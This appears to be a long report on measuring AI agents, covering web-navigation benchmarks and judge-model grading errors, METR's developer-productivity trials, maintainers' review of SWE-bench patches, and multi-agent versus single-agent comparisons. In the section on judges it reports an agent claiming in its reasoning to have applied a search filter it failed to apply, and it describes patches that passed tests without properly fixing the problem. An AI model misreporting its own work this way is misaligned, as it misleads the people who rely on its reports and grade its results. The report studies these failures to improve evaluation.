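Anthropic's Claude Computer Use completed 56.3% of the tasks with Claude 3.7 and 29.0% with Claude 3.5. SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, completed 30.7%, slightly more than Browser Use or Agent-E.

On average, the agents' success rate fell by 31.6 points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 points from medium to hard ones. More than half of Operator's errors (57.7%) involved filtering or sorting. For example, when a task asked for used cars from 2004 to 2012, Operator set the filter to 2001 to 2012.

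The comparison between agents was somewhat uneven. SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E could take at most 25 steps per task, while Operator's runs often produced more than 100 screenshots and took up to 44 minutes. Some of Operator's lead may therefore come from working longer.

### How WebJudge grades a run

Judging 1,800 runs by hand is slow, so Xue and colleagues also designed an automatic method called WebJudge. It has three steps:

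1. A model reads the task and lists its explicit requirements, such as "model years 2004 to 2012" and "sort by highest price".
2. The model describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those rated 3 or higher.
3. The model reads the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of the agent's actions, and returns "success" or "failure".

The selection in step 2 matters for long runs because a judge given only the last screenshot can miss a filter the agent set earlier, while one given a hundred can exceed its context limit. WebJudge also does not use the agent's final answer, so an invented list of cars cannot affect its verdict. However, it could pass an agent that opened the right page but reported the wrong price.

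WebJudge's verdicts matched people's on 83.6% of runs when it used GPT-4o and 85.7% when it used OpenAI's o4-mini. A version with a small model trained to select the screenshots reached 87.0% and was cheaper to run.

### How false acceptances inflate a score

An agreement rate of about 85% does not by itself reveal how far a score is wrong, because it does not separate false passes from false failures. Let s be the share of runs that people pass, f the share of failed runs that the judge wrongly passes, and m the share of successful runs that it wrongly fails. Then

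reported pass rate = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

agreement = 1 − sm − (1 − s)f

Xue and colleagues published the human pass rate, the judge's pass rate and the agreement between them for each agent, which is enough to work out f and m. For Browser Use, people passed 30.0% of the runs, GPT-4o as the judge passed 40.1%, and the two agreed on 81.4%. The judge therefore disagreed with people on 18.6% of the runs, and its pass rate was 10.1 points too high. False acceptances must make up (18.6 + 10.1)/2, or about 14.4%, of all runs, and false rejections about 4.3%.

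In a set of 300 runs, human graders would pass 90 and fail 210. The judge would pass 77 of those 90 and 43 of the 210, so it would report 120 successes, or 40%, and more than a third of them would be false. If the judge's error rates stayed the same, an agent that failed every task would still score about 20%.

The same calculation for Operator and for o4-mini gives quite different error rates:

| Agent | Judge model | People's pass rate | Judge's pass rate | Failures passed (f) | Successes failed (m) |
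|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | GPT-4o | 30.0% | 40.1% | 20% | 14% |
| Browser Use | o4-mini | 30.0% | 26.0% | 5% | 24% |
| Operator | GPT-4o | 61.3% | 71.8% | 37% | 6% |
| Operator | o4-mini | 61.3% | 58.3% | 17% | 16% |

As the judge, GPT-4o wrongly passed 37% of Operator's failures but only 20% of Browser Use's. Operator's failures may have been harder to spot, since a filter set three years too wide looks much like a correct one. Because the error rate varies between agents, a developer cannot measure a judge's error on one agent and use it to correct another's score. o4-mini wrongly passed fewer failures but rejected more real successes, so its scores were slightly too low.

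Checking by hand only the runs that a judge did not pass can make the inflation worse. Akkil and colleagues point out that Browser Use's developers had people review the WebVoyager runs that their judge had marked as failed or unknown, but not those it had passed. In the example of 300 runs, this would add the 13 successes that the judge wrongly rejected and keep all 43 failures that it wrongly passed, raising the score from 40% to 44%.

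### Judges compared with experts

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested judges on a wider range of web tasks, taken from five benchmarks that included WebArena but not WebVoyager. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by agents using four models. The researchers measured each of 12 judges' precision, which is the share of the runs a judge passed that the experts had also passed. The best judge, which used GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of its passes were wrong.

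Human judgement varies too. When a second expert labelled some of the runs, the two experts agreed 89.3% of the time. WebJudge's agreement rate of 85.7% is not far below that, although it was measured on different runs.

Many of the judges' mistakes came from treating the agent's claims as true. In one run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter but wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated this. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge counted this as a purchase.

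WebArena and similar benchmarks check each task with fixed rules instead of judge models. Lù and colleagues found that these rules had higher precision than judge models, at 83.8%, but recognised only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. For a question about the national park closest to Maine's largest city, the rules accept only the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and fail an agent that gives the same name in a full sentence.

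Either kind of automatic grader can change which agent ranks higher. On WebArena, experts passed 42.3% of the GPT-4o agent's runs and 33.3% of those by an agent using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. A GPT-4o judge passed 50.0% and 52.6%, and the fixed rules passed 25.6% and 29.5%, so both ranked the Qwen agent higher. With at most 100 tasks per agent, the experts' nine-point gap could be partly chance, but the reversal comes from the graders because all three methods graded the same runs.

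Xue and colleagues also used WebJudge to grade these runs. With o4-mini, its precision was 82.0%, well above that of the other judges, but it passed only 47.8% of the successful runs. A developer could be reasonably confident that a run it passed had succeeded, but its pass rate would seriously underestimate the agent's success rate.

### Emergence WebVoyager

Akkil and colleagues, most of them at Emergence AI, revised WebVoyager instead of replacing it. They audited its tasks and found expired dates, easy questions, and wording that reasonable judges could interpret differently. For example, one task is to search for the latest preprints about quantum computing. Some judges would pass an agent once the search results appeared, while others would expect it to name a paper.

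The original tasks also do not require the agent to stay on the starting website. An agent that cannot use the recipe site Allrecipes can look for a vegetarian lasagne recipe elsewhere and still pass. Akkil and colleagues consider this unrealistic for companies that restrict agents to approved sites. Developers also used different procedures. Agent-E's developers counted a CAPTCHA as a failure, while many others did not report how they handled one.

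The revised benchmark, Emergence WebVoyager, has 535 tasks and stricter rules:

- The agent must complete the task on the website named in the instructions.
- A person may help only with a CAPTCHA on a site that the task requires.
- The agent may retry after an outside problem, such as a website outage, but not after its own mistake or a bug in its software.
- Two people judge each task separately, using written criteria for what counts as success.

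The two judges agreed 95.9% of the time. If each passed about 69% of the runs, Cohen's kappa was about 0.90, compared with roughly 0.7 among the three people who judged the original benchmark. The criteria clearly made judging more consistent, but high agreement doesn't mean the criteria are good.

Operator scored 68.6% under these rules, 18 points below the 87% OpenAI had published. It completed every task on Apple's website but only 35% of those on Booking.com, where many tasks involve calendars and filters. Tasks took between 29 seconds and nearly 23 minutes.

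### Where the differences could come from

Chance explains little of Operator's drop, because the margin of error on 535 tasks is about four points. The change of tasks probably explains more. If Operator had solved all of the roughly 15% of original tasks that Akkil and colleagues considered too easy, it would have scored about 85% on the rest. If it had then failed all of the roughly 10% of revised tasks that are meant to be more demanding, its score would have fallen to about 76%. Even these extreme assumptions leave seven or eight points of the drop unexplained.

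The remaining gap could come from the stricter rules, the human judges or the tasks that OpenAI left out. OpenAI did not say which tasks it removed or how it graded the runs, so nobody can separate these effects. The date of the test is a less likely cause. A sample task with travel dates in May 2025 suggests the test was run around the end of April, three months after OpenAI announced Operator. Websites had little time to change, although OpenAI could have updated the agent.

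The judge alone probably does not explain Browser Use's 59-point drop, from 89.1% on WebVoyager to 30.0% on Online-Mind2Web. On the Online-Mind2Web tasks, the results of WebVoyager's judging method differed from human judgments on 28.7% of Browser Use's runs. Even if every difference had been a failed run judged successful, the method would have given Browser Use 58.7%, still 30 points below its WebVoyager score. Unless the judge was much less accurate on WebVoyager itself, at least half of the drop came from harder tasks and different conditions, including the 25-step limit and the instruction not to use Google.

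The simple search agent gives the clearest evidence about the tasks, because the agent and the human grading stayed the same. Its score fell from 51% to 22%, but the size of that drop cannot be generalized to other agents, since this one could only search.

### From finding data to analysing it

Scores fell more when researchers changed the kind of work. For *WebDS*, Hsu, Yam and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight specialists, including journalists and data scientists, then wrote 870 tasks on 29 data-heavy websites. One simple task is to find Apple's lowest share price between 2000 and 2020. A longer one is to find a university's enrolment figures by ethnic group, compare them with national trends and write a report with recommendations for a planning committee.

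Browser Use with GPT-4o completed 13.2% of the WebDS tasks. Hsu and colleagues list the same combination at 81.1% on WebVoyager, below the 89.1% its developers advertised. People completed about 90% of the WebDS tasks, so most were feasible. The agents often repeated failed actions, took shortcuts or contradicted the data they had found.

WebDS also requires an agent to combine sources, calculate and sometimes write up the result, so the 68-point gap does not mean that the WebVoyager score was wrong by that much. A developer who needs an agent to collect error statistics from several dashboards and explain a trend would learn more from WebDS than from WebVoyager. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its 13.2% score does not show what agents can do now.

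### Online-Mind2Web scores in 2026

Newer agents have solved most of Online-Mind2Web. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a score of 92.8% using screenshots alone, compared with 61.3% for Operator in 2025. Judge error cannot explain this improvement. Even if OpenAI's judge had passed 37% of the failed runs, the highest rate in the table above, and rejected no successes, GPT-5.4's true score would be about 89%. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* leaderboard, last updated in April 2026, ranks a commercial version of Browser Use first at 97.0%.

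The order of the top entries is much less certain because developers use different judges. Browser Use's developers built their own judge for the 97.0% result. Steel.dev lists Navigator, an agent from the company Yutori, at 78.7% with human judges and 64.7% with WebJudge.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.5% in one developer's scaffold but 65.8% when the research institute Ai2 tested it for comparison with its own agent, MolmoWeb 2, released in December 2026. According to a post on a Korean PyTorch forum, *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), the largest version of MolmoWeb 2 also has two scores, both reported by Ai2: 75.3% as the main result and 63.0% in an appendix, probably because the test settings differed. Only the 75.3% is higher than the 65.8% Ai2 measured for Claude Opus 4.6.

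An outdated leaderboard can also make current agents look worse than they are. The *Online Mind2Web* page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard still has a top score of 42.3%, from GPT-5 running in SeeAct, because the project has stopped adding new models.

WebVoyager is still easier than Online-Mind2Web, but the gap between scores on the two tests has narrowed. Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026) reports 94.2% on WebVoyager and 75.3% on Online-Mind2Web for the largest version of MolmoWeb 2. Ai2's model card *MolmoWeb 8B* reports 78.2% and 35.3% for a smaller agent from earlier that year. Le Fil IA's comparison also includes the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, which scored higher than MolmoWeb 2 on WebVoyager (95.4%) but lower on Online-Mind2Web (70.7%).

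## Passing tests compared with maintainers' decisions and developers' time, 2025–2026

In the web navigation studies, people checked the judge models by grading the same runs. The equivalent check for SWE-bench is to have the projects' maintainers review patches that passed the tests. METR, which timed engineers on six SWE-bench tasks, did this in March 2026. Its earlier work had measured usefulness differently, by comparing how long developers took to finish their own tasks with and without AI.

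### Developers took longer with AI in early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs and feature requests to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not reserve the easy ones for AI.

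On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They reported their own working times, including time spent on revisions after code review.

The researchers measured the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

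A negative value means that AI saved time. The result was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so the tasks took longer with AI. The developers and two groups of outside experts had all predicted a saving:

| | Change in time | Time for a task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
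| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take a long time. AI slowed them down, but they had expected it to save them time and still believed after the study that it had.

Tasks with AI took 34% longer in the raw averages. Those tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for this.

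Screen recordings suggest where the time went. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five: the developers overestimated the AI's usefulness, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The trial was too small to show how much each factor mattered. Inexperience with Cursor does not seem to explain the slowdown, since developers who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount.

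According to METR, the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. An agent with that success rate can still slow a developer down, because the developer has to instruct it and check its work whether or not it succeeds. Suppose this takes 15 minutes per task, and the developer does the task by hand whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds half the time, a 60-minute task will take 15 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 minutes on average. A developer who knows the code well enough to finish by hand in 30 minutes will save no time, because 15 + 0.5 × 30 is also 30. If slow checking raises the 15 minutes to 35, the 60-minute task will take an average of 65 minutes with the agent.

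The trial therefore does not contradict the benchmark scores, and it provides little evidence about other kinds of work. Becker and colleagues thought AI might well save time in small new projects or unfamiliar code. They also expected better models to help experienced developers in projects like those in the trial.

### Patches that passed the tests but were not ready to use

In August 2025, METR evaluated a single agent working alone on 18 tasks similar to those in the trial. The tasks came from two of the trial's projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis, and had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold, and METR ran the tests from the original pull requests on its patches, as SWE-bench does.

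One task was to add a function that cuts text without splitting any visible character. This is hard because one visible character, such as an emoji of a family of four, can consist of several characters joined together. The developer had written 26 tests, covering emoji, Hindi and Chinese text, and positions counted from the end. Tests like these can show whether the function cuts text in the right place, but not whether the agent documented it or wrote adequate tests of its own.

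The agent's patches passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR staff then reviewed 15 patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and these had many of the same faults as the others:

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
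| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make an agent's passing patch ready to merge, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole task. The agent would still have saved a good deal of time on such tasks if the developer could quickly tell which patches were worth repairing. METR considers these estimates very rough because its staff based them on comparisons with the human versions and did not ask the projects' maintainers.

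Four passing patches are also too few to establish how often such patches are ready to merge. Even if 53% of all such patches were ready, there would be a 5% chance of finding none among four. Both projects are strict about tests and documentation, so a small company might accept code that they would send back.

### A second trial that developers did not want to join

In August 2025, METR started a larger trial to find out whether newer tools, such as the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, had changed the result. Ten of the original 16 developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. A random draw again decided whether they could use AI on each task. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) described the data as an unreliable guide to AI's current effect.

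METR (2026) published separate estimates for the returning and new developers:

| | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Time for a task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes |

The negative figures mean that tasks took less time with AI. METR's post calls the −18% a "speedup", but some secondary summaries misreport it as a slowdown. Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

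METR distrusts the figures mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that required them to do half of their tasks without it, so the developers who expected the most from AI were the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

Of the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said in a survey that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

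A trial could understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and AI would cut seven of them to 55 minutes and three to 20 minutes. If the developer submits only the seven, the trial will find a saving of 8%, compared with 26% over all ten.

An outside reanalysis supports the idea that the withheld tasks were the ones where AI helped most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI saved 6% of developers' time across the whole sample, but 12% on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. The developer who appeared to benefit most saved 25%. These estimates cover only tasks that developers were willing to submit, so they don't show how much time AI would have saved on the tasks they withheld.

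The timing was unreliable too. Some developers ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy. If a developer spends 5 minutes instructing an agent, which then works on a bug for 40 minutes, the task could be counted as 5 minutes or 45. Other developers did not finish the tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none of them.

METR concluded that the trial probably underestimates how much time AI saves, and that AI was probably saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier. This seems reasonable, since developers refusing to join and withholding tasks would both hide savings. But, as METR acknowledges, the data cannot show how large the saving was.

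Surveys of developers are not a reliable way to measure how much AI helps them. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but respondents put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026). One reason may be that AI makes it easy to do extra, less important tasks, such as building an attractive dashboard. METR's own staff, who knew that developers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, reported the smallest gains of any group.

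Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of withheld tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published in November, participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains AI models. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part but also means the study cannot show how much time either model saves compared with working by hand.

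### What maintainers accepted

For its March 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier benchmark runs of five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

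The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub as they would in an ordinary code review, either accepting it or requesting changes, and gave a reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written the patch, and asked them to overlook missing tests because the agents had not been told to include any. This made the new study more lenient toward the agents than the August review, in which every patch that passed the original tests lacked adequate tests of its own.

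Maintainers do not always agree with one another, or even with their own earlier decisions. METR therefore mixed in 47 of the human-written reference fixes, which these projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They judged about 85% of the reference fixes, including those they accepted, to be at least 80% of the way to a mergeable change.

METR used the 68% to adjust the results for the AI-written patches:

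adjusted acceptance rate = share of AI-written patches accepted ÷ share of reference fixes accepted

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. This means the model's patches are half as likely to be accepted as the reference fixes, which are known to have been good enough. The benchmark scores need no adjustment because all the reference fixes pass the tests.

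On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points lower than the test score (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the maintainers accepted roughly four in ten of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests, compared with about seven in ten of the human-written ones.

The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 reference fixes. By the usual formula, the 68% baseline has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR did not include in its intervals. If the true figure were 55%, the gap would shrink from 24 points to about 16, which is still large, so the main finding does not depend on the exact baseline.

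METR also had to assume that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it showed maintainers 31 such patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid solution. The sample was small and not random, but it suggests this assumption did not create the gap.

### Why they refused patches

METR sorted the refusals by their main reason. Some patches had poor code quality, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Some broke other parts of the program. Others did not properly fix the problem, even though they passed the tests. A patch that stops the calendar program from crashing by ending every open-ended event at midnight could belong in this group.

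Some of these reasons matter more to a developer than others. Someone writing a single-use program might not care about a project's naming rules but would care about an unfixed bug. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that many of the refusals were for functional errors, so relaxing style standards would not close the whole gap. Even fair tests can miss such errors because they check only the cases the original developer thought of. In 2026, OpenAI also reported defects in the tests themselves, which are a separate problem.

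Models with similar test results also differed in code quality. Sixty patches from Claude Opus 4, 61 from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests. But METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

METR also expressed the difference in task length, estimating how long a person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on test results and 8 minutes based on maintainers' decisions. The exact figures are uncertain because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks, but METR considers the large difference between them robust.

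### Whether the gap is growing

The test scores also rose faster than the adjusted acceptance rate, by 9.6 percentage points a year. If this continued, the benchmark would become more misleading as models improved. The evidence is weak, however, because the difference has a standard error of 5.5 points and is not statistically significant at the 5% level. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the top model on the benchmark at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1.

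The three projects did not agree on the trend either:

| Project | Average gap between tests and maintainers | Yearly change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 points | −12.1 points |
| Sphinx | 23.3 points | +21.4 points |
| pytest | 43.1 points | +23.7 points |

Maintainers were stricter than the tests in all three projects, but the gap narrowed over time in scikit-learn and widened in the others. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so the large gap for pytest could be due to a strict maintainer as much as to the project itself.

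### The limits of the review

METR's study measures how often an agent's first submission is good enough, which is a stricter standard than whether the agent would eventually succeed. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human developer who used the wrong naming style would be told in review and fix it in a few minutes. METR thinks that better instructions could also have prevented many of the maintainers' rejections, and it does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code.

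The review also differed from an ordinary one. The projects' automated checks did not work on the old versions of the code, so maintainers judged the patches without them. The issues were years old, and maintainers might have recognised the human-written reference fixes that their projects had merged. If this made them more willing to accept those fixes, it would have raised the human baseline and made the AI-written patches look worse by comparison.

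The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Claude Opus 5 has since solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified, but METR's maintainers did not review any of its patches. The 24-point gap may have changed considerably since the study, so subtracting it from 97% would be a mistake. Some evidence suggests that newer models still fall short on less tidy work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Those tasks were not SWE-bench repairs, however, so the result does not show how many of today's patches a maintainer would accept.

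### Agents' changes in live projects

In live projects, people can choose which of an agent's changes to submit and can revise them after a review. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared pull requests meant to make programs faster. Projects merged 57% of those written by agents and 65% of those written by people, a much smaller difference than in METR's review. But the median time to merge was about two minutes for agents' merged changes and more than two and a half hours for people's. Two minutes is hardly enough for a careful review, so some of these merges may be weak evidence of the code's quality.

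A merge is also an imperfect standard because a maintainer can accept a change that does not work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) ran 30 agent-written performance fixes that projects had merged. Nine made no significant difference to speed or made it worse. The study could also run the accompanying tests on the old code for 28 of the fixes. In 17 cases the tests passed, so they could not have shown the maintainer whether the fix had any effect.

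Reviewing code also takes time, which may explain why companies gain less from agents than their individual developers seem to. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 companies to compare early adopters of AI tools with companies that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents increased pull requests by 23%. Finished tasks, counted once the code was in use, rose by a small amount that could have been chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

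Chen and Stratton attribute this to a bottleneck in code review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The companies' records run to March 2026, so they cover more recent tools than METR's first trial. The records also include companies where only some developers used agents, which would make the effect on pull requests look smaller than it was for those developers.

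### What remains unknown about agent teams

All the patches in METR's two reviews came from single agents, not multi-agent teams such as Aime. Aime's score on SWE-bench Verified is based on the same tests, so its passing patches could have the same kinds of faults. But the gap between passing tests and maintainers' approval could be quite different in size for a team.

A team of agents might do better if one member checked the code against the project's written guidelines before submission, looking for faults such as missing documentation and ignored conventions. The reviewer would have more trouble with unwritten knowledge, which the developers in the first trial said their AI tools lacked. A team might do worse if several members wrote parts of the same patch in different styles. To find out, maintainers would have to review patches by a team and by a single agent for the same issues, without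 knowing which was which. The single agent should also review its own work, or the comparison would only show that checking helps.

METR's trials also don't show how running several agents at once affects developers' time. In the first trial, developers generally worked with AI on one task at a time, and in the second, running several agents made the time measurements unreliable. METR (2026) studied this way of working separately, using records of 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its technical staff. A model estimated how long each piece of work would have taken without AI. By these estimates, the staff completed their AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast, but METR regards these figures as upper limits, partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

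The person with the highest figure had an average of 2.74 agents running at once, while the other six averaged between 1.07 and 1.57. This suggests that running agents in parallel may save time, but it is one person's result, and that person may have chosen tasks that suited the method. The person also did most of the orchestrator's job, since on average they directed 2.32 of the 2.74 agents separately, and those agents started the rest as helpers.

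## Teams compared with single agents under equal conditions, 2025–2026

In June 2025, Anthropic described a team of agents that had done much better than a single agent at research, while Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told developers not to build teams. Since then, several research groups have given teams and single agents the same models to find out how much of a team's score comes from teamwork. On GAIA, most of the teams did about as well as a single agent or worse.

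### The cases for and against teams

Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* describes a lead agent that sends several subagents to search at the same time. Each subagent can read a great deal in its own context before passing the most important findings to the lead agent. Anthropic found that this worked best for questions that branch into several independent directions. For example, a developer who needs to know the licences of 40 software libraries could give ten to each of four agents, because none of them would need to know what the others had found.

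On Anthropic's internal research test, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. But teams also use more computation, which Anthropic measures in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In its data, single agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chat conversations, and teams used about 15 times as many, nearly 4 times the single-agent figure. A single agent might also have done better with a larger token budget.

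Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, argued the opposite in a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a later conversation with him, compares splitting a task among agents to a game of telephone, in which information gets lost as people pass it on. In its example, agents make a copy of the video game Flappy Bird. If one draws the background and another draws the bird, each has to choose a visual style, and the two styles may clash even if each agent does its own part well. *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes Yan's conclusion that "in 2025, running multiple agents in collaboration only results in fragile systems". He reasoned that decisions were too dispersed and that agents could not share enough context.

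The two companies were mostly describing different kinds of work. An orchestrator can list the licences of 40 libraries without reconciling them, but the parts of a program have to work together.

### Six teams against one agent

In June 2026, Fu and colleagues compared six published team designs with a single agent. All used GPT-4.1, the same available tools and the same grader. The single agent could pass web research to a search helper.

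The main comparison covered 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks in mathematics, reading, reasoning, short programs and following instructions. Each system attempted every task three times, and the table shows the averages.

| System | How it produces an answer | Accuracy | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | Tries variations of an agent's instructions and merges the answers | 79.7% | 30,000 |
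| Single agent | Works alone, apart from the search helper | 76.7% | 24,000 |
| ChatEval | Three "experts" discuss the task, and an extractor writes the answer | 74.9% | 103,000 |
| LLM-Debate | Two identical agents debate, and an aggregator writes the answer | 74.7% | 33,000 |
| Jarvis | A controller plans, hands out subtasks and combines the results | 69.3% | 9,000 |
| CAMEL | One agent gives instructions and feedback to another | 68.6% | 8,000 |
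| AutoGen | One agent answers and revises after a critic's review | 67.9% | 12,000 |

EvoAgent beat the single agent by 3.05 percentage points on average and led in all three runs. The other five teams trailed in every run. ChatEval scored lower than the single agent despite using more than four times as many tokens.

EvoAgent's lead came mainly from BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, where it scored 94.6% and the single agent scored 78.3%. That gap accounts for about two-thirds of EvoAgent's net gain in correct answers. On the other nine benchmarks combined, it led by about 1.2 points.

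It is also doubtful that EvoAgent's gain came from teamwork. Its candidate agents answer without exchanging messages, and a final model call merges up to five of their answers. A single agent could similarly attempt the task several times and combine its own answers. Fu and colleagues did not compare EvoAgent with such an agent, so the result may only show that extra attempts help.

Results also differed greatly between tasks, so a team's average score is a poor guide to its performance on a particular one. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, ChatEval scored 85.3% and the single agent 63.1%. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, ChatEval scored 4.4% and the single agent 48.9%.

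### How a discussion can lose the right answer

Fu and colleagues looked more closely at ChatEval's answers to school mathematics problems. In this design, a Math Expert, a Logic Expert and a Critical Thinking Expert speak in turn for two rounds. An extractor then reads the discussion and writes the final answer. For 371 problems, the researchers could compare the Math Expert's first answer with the team's final one:

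| Math Expert's first answer | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 314 | 36 |
| Wrong | 6 | 15 |

The team corrected 6 wrong answers but changed 36 correct ones to wrong ones, so accuracy fell from 94% for the first answers to 86% for the final answers.

In one problem, there are 3 apples, 5 bananas and 6 oranges, and someone eats two pieces of fruit. The Math Expert correctly answered 12, and the last recorded expert answer was also 12, but the team's final answer was 10, which is what you get by subtracting the two eaten pieces twice. The error must therefore have come after the discussion, when the team produced its final output. Fu and colleagues did not establish what caused the other 35 losses. In some of them, one expert may have talked another out of a correct answer.

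A discussion has more to lose when the first answer is usually right. Let p be the share of first answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the discussion fixes, and b the share of correct answers that it breaks. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p)f − pb.

In these records, f was 6/21, or 29%, and b was 36/350, or 10%. The team was much more likely to fix a wrong answer than to break a correct one, but there were nearly 17 correct answers for every wrong one. At the same rates, discussion would improve accuracy only if fewer than about 74% of first answers were correct. The rates would probably differ on other tasks, since errors on harder problems may be more difficult to fix.

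### The same teams on GAIA

Fu and colleagues also ran the seven systems once on GAIA's 165 validation questions and repeated the comparison with a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. They graded the answers with a judge model and reviewed its grades by hand, so the scores are not directly comparable with official GAIA scores.

| System | Correct with GPT-4.1 | Accuracy with GPT-4.1 | Tokens per question with GPT-4.1 | Accuracy with Qwen3-32B |
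|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis | 77 | 46.7% | 332,000 | 26.1% |
| CAMEL | 65 | 39.4% | 469,000 | 25.5% |
| ChatEval | 63 | 38.2% | 1,887,000 | 19.4% |
| Single agent | 62 | 37.6% | 460,000 | 30.9% |
| LLM-Debate | 61 | 37.0% | 415,000 | 17.6% |
| EvoAgent | 60 | 36.4% | 1,574,000 | 24.2% |
| AutoGen | 59 | 35.8% | 383,000 | 18.8% |

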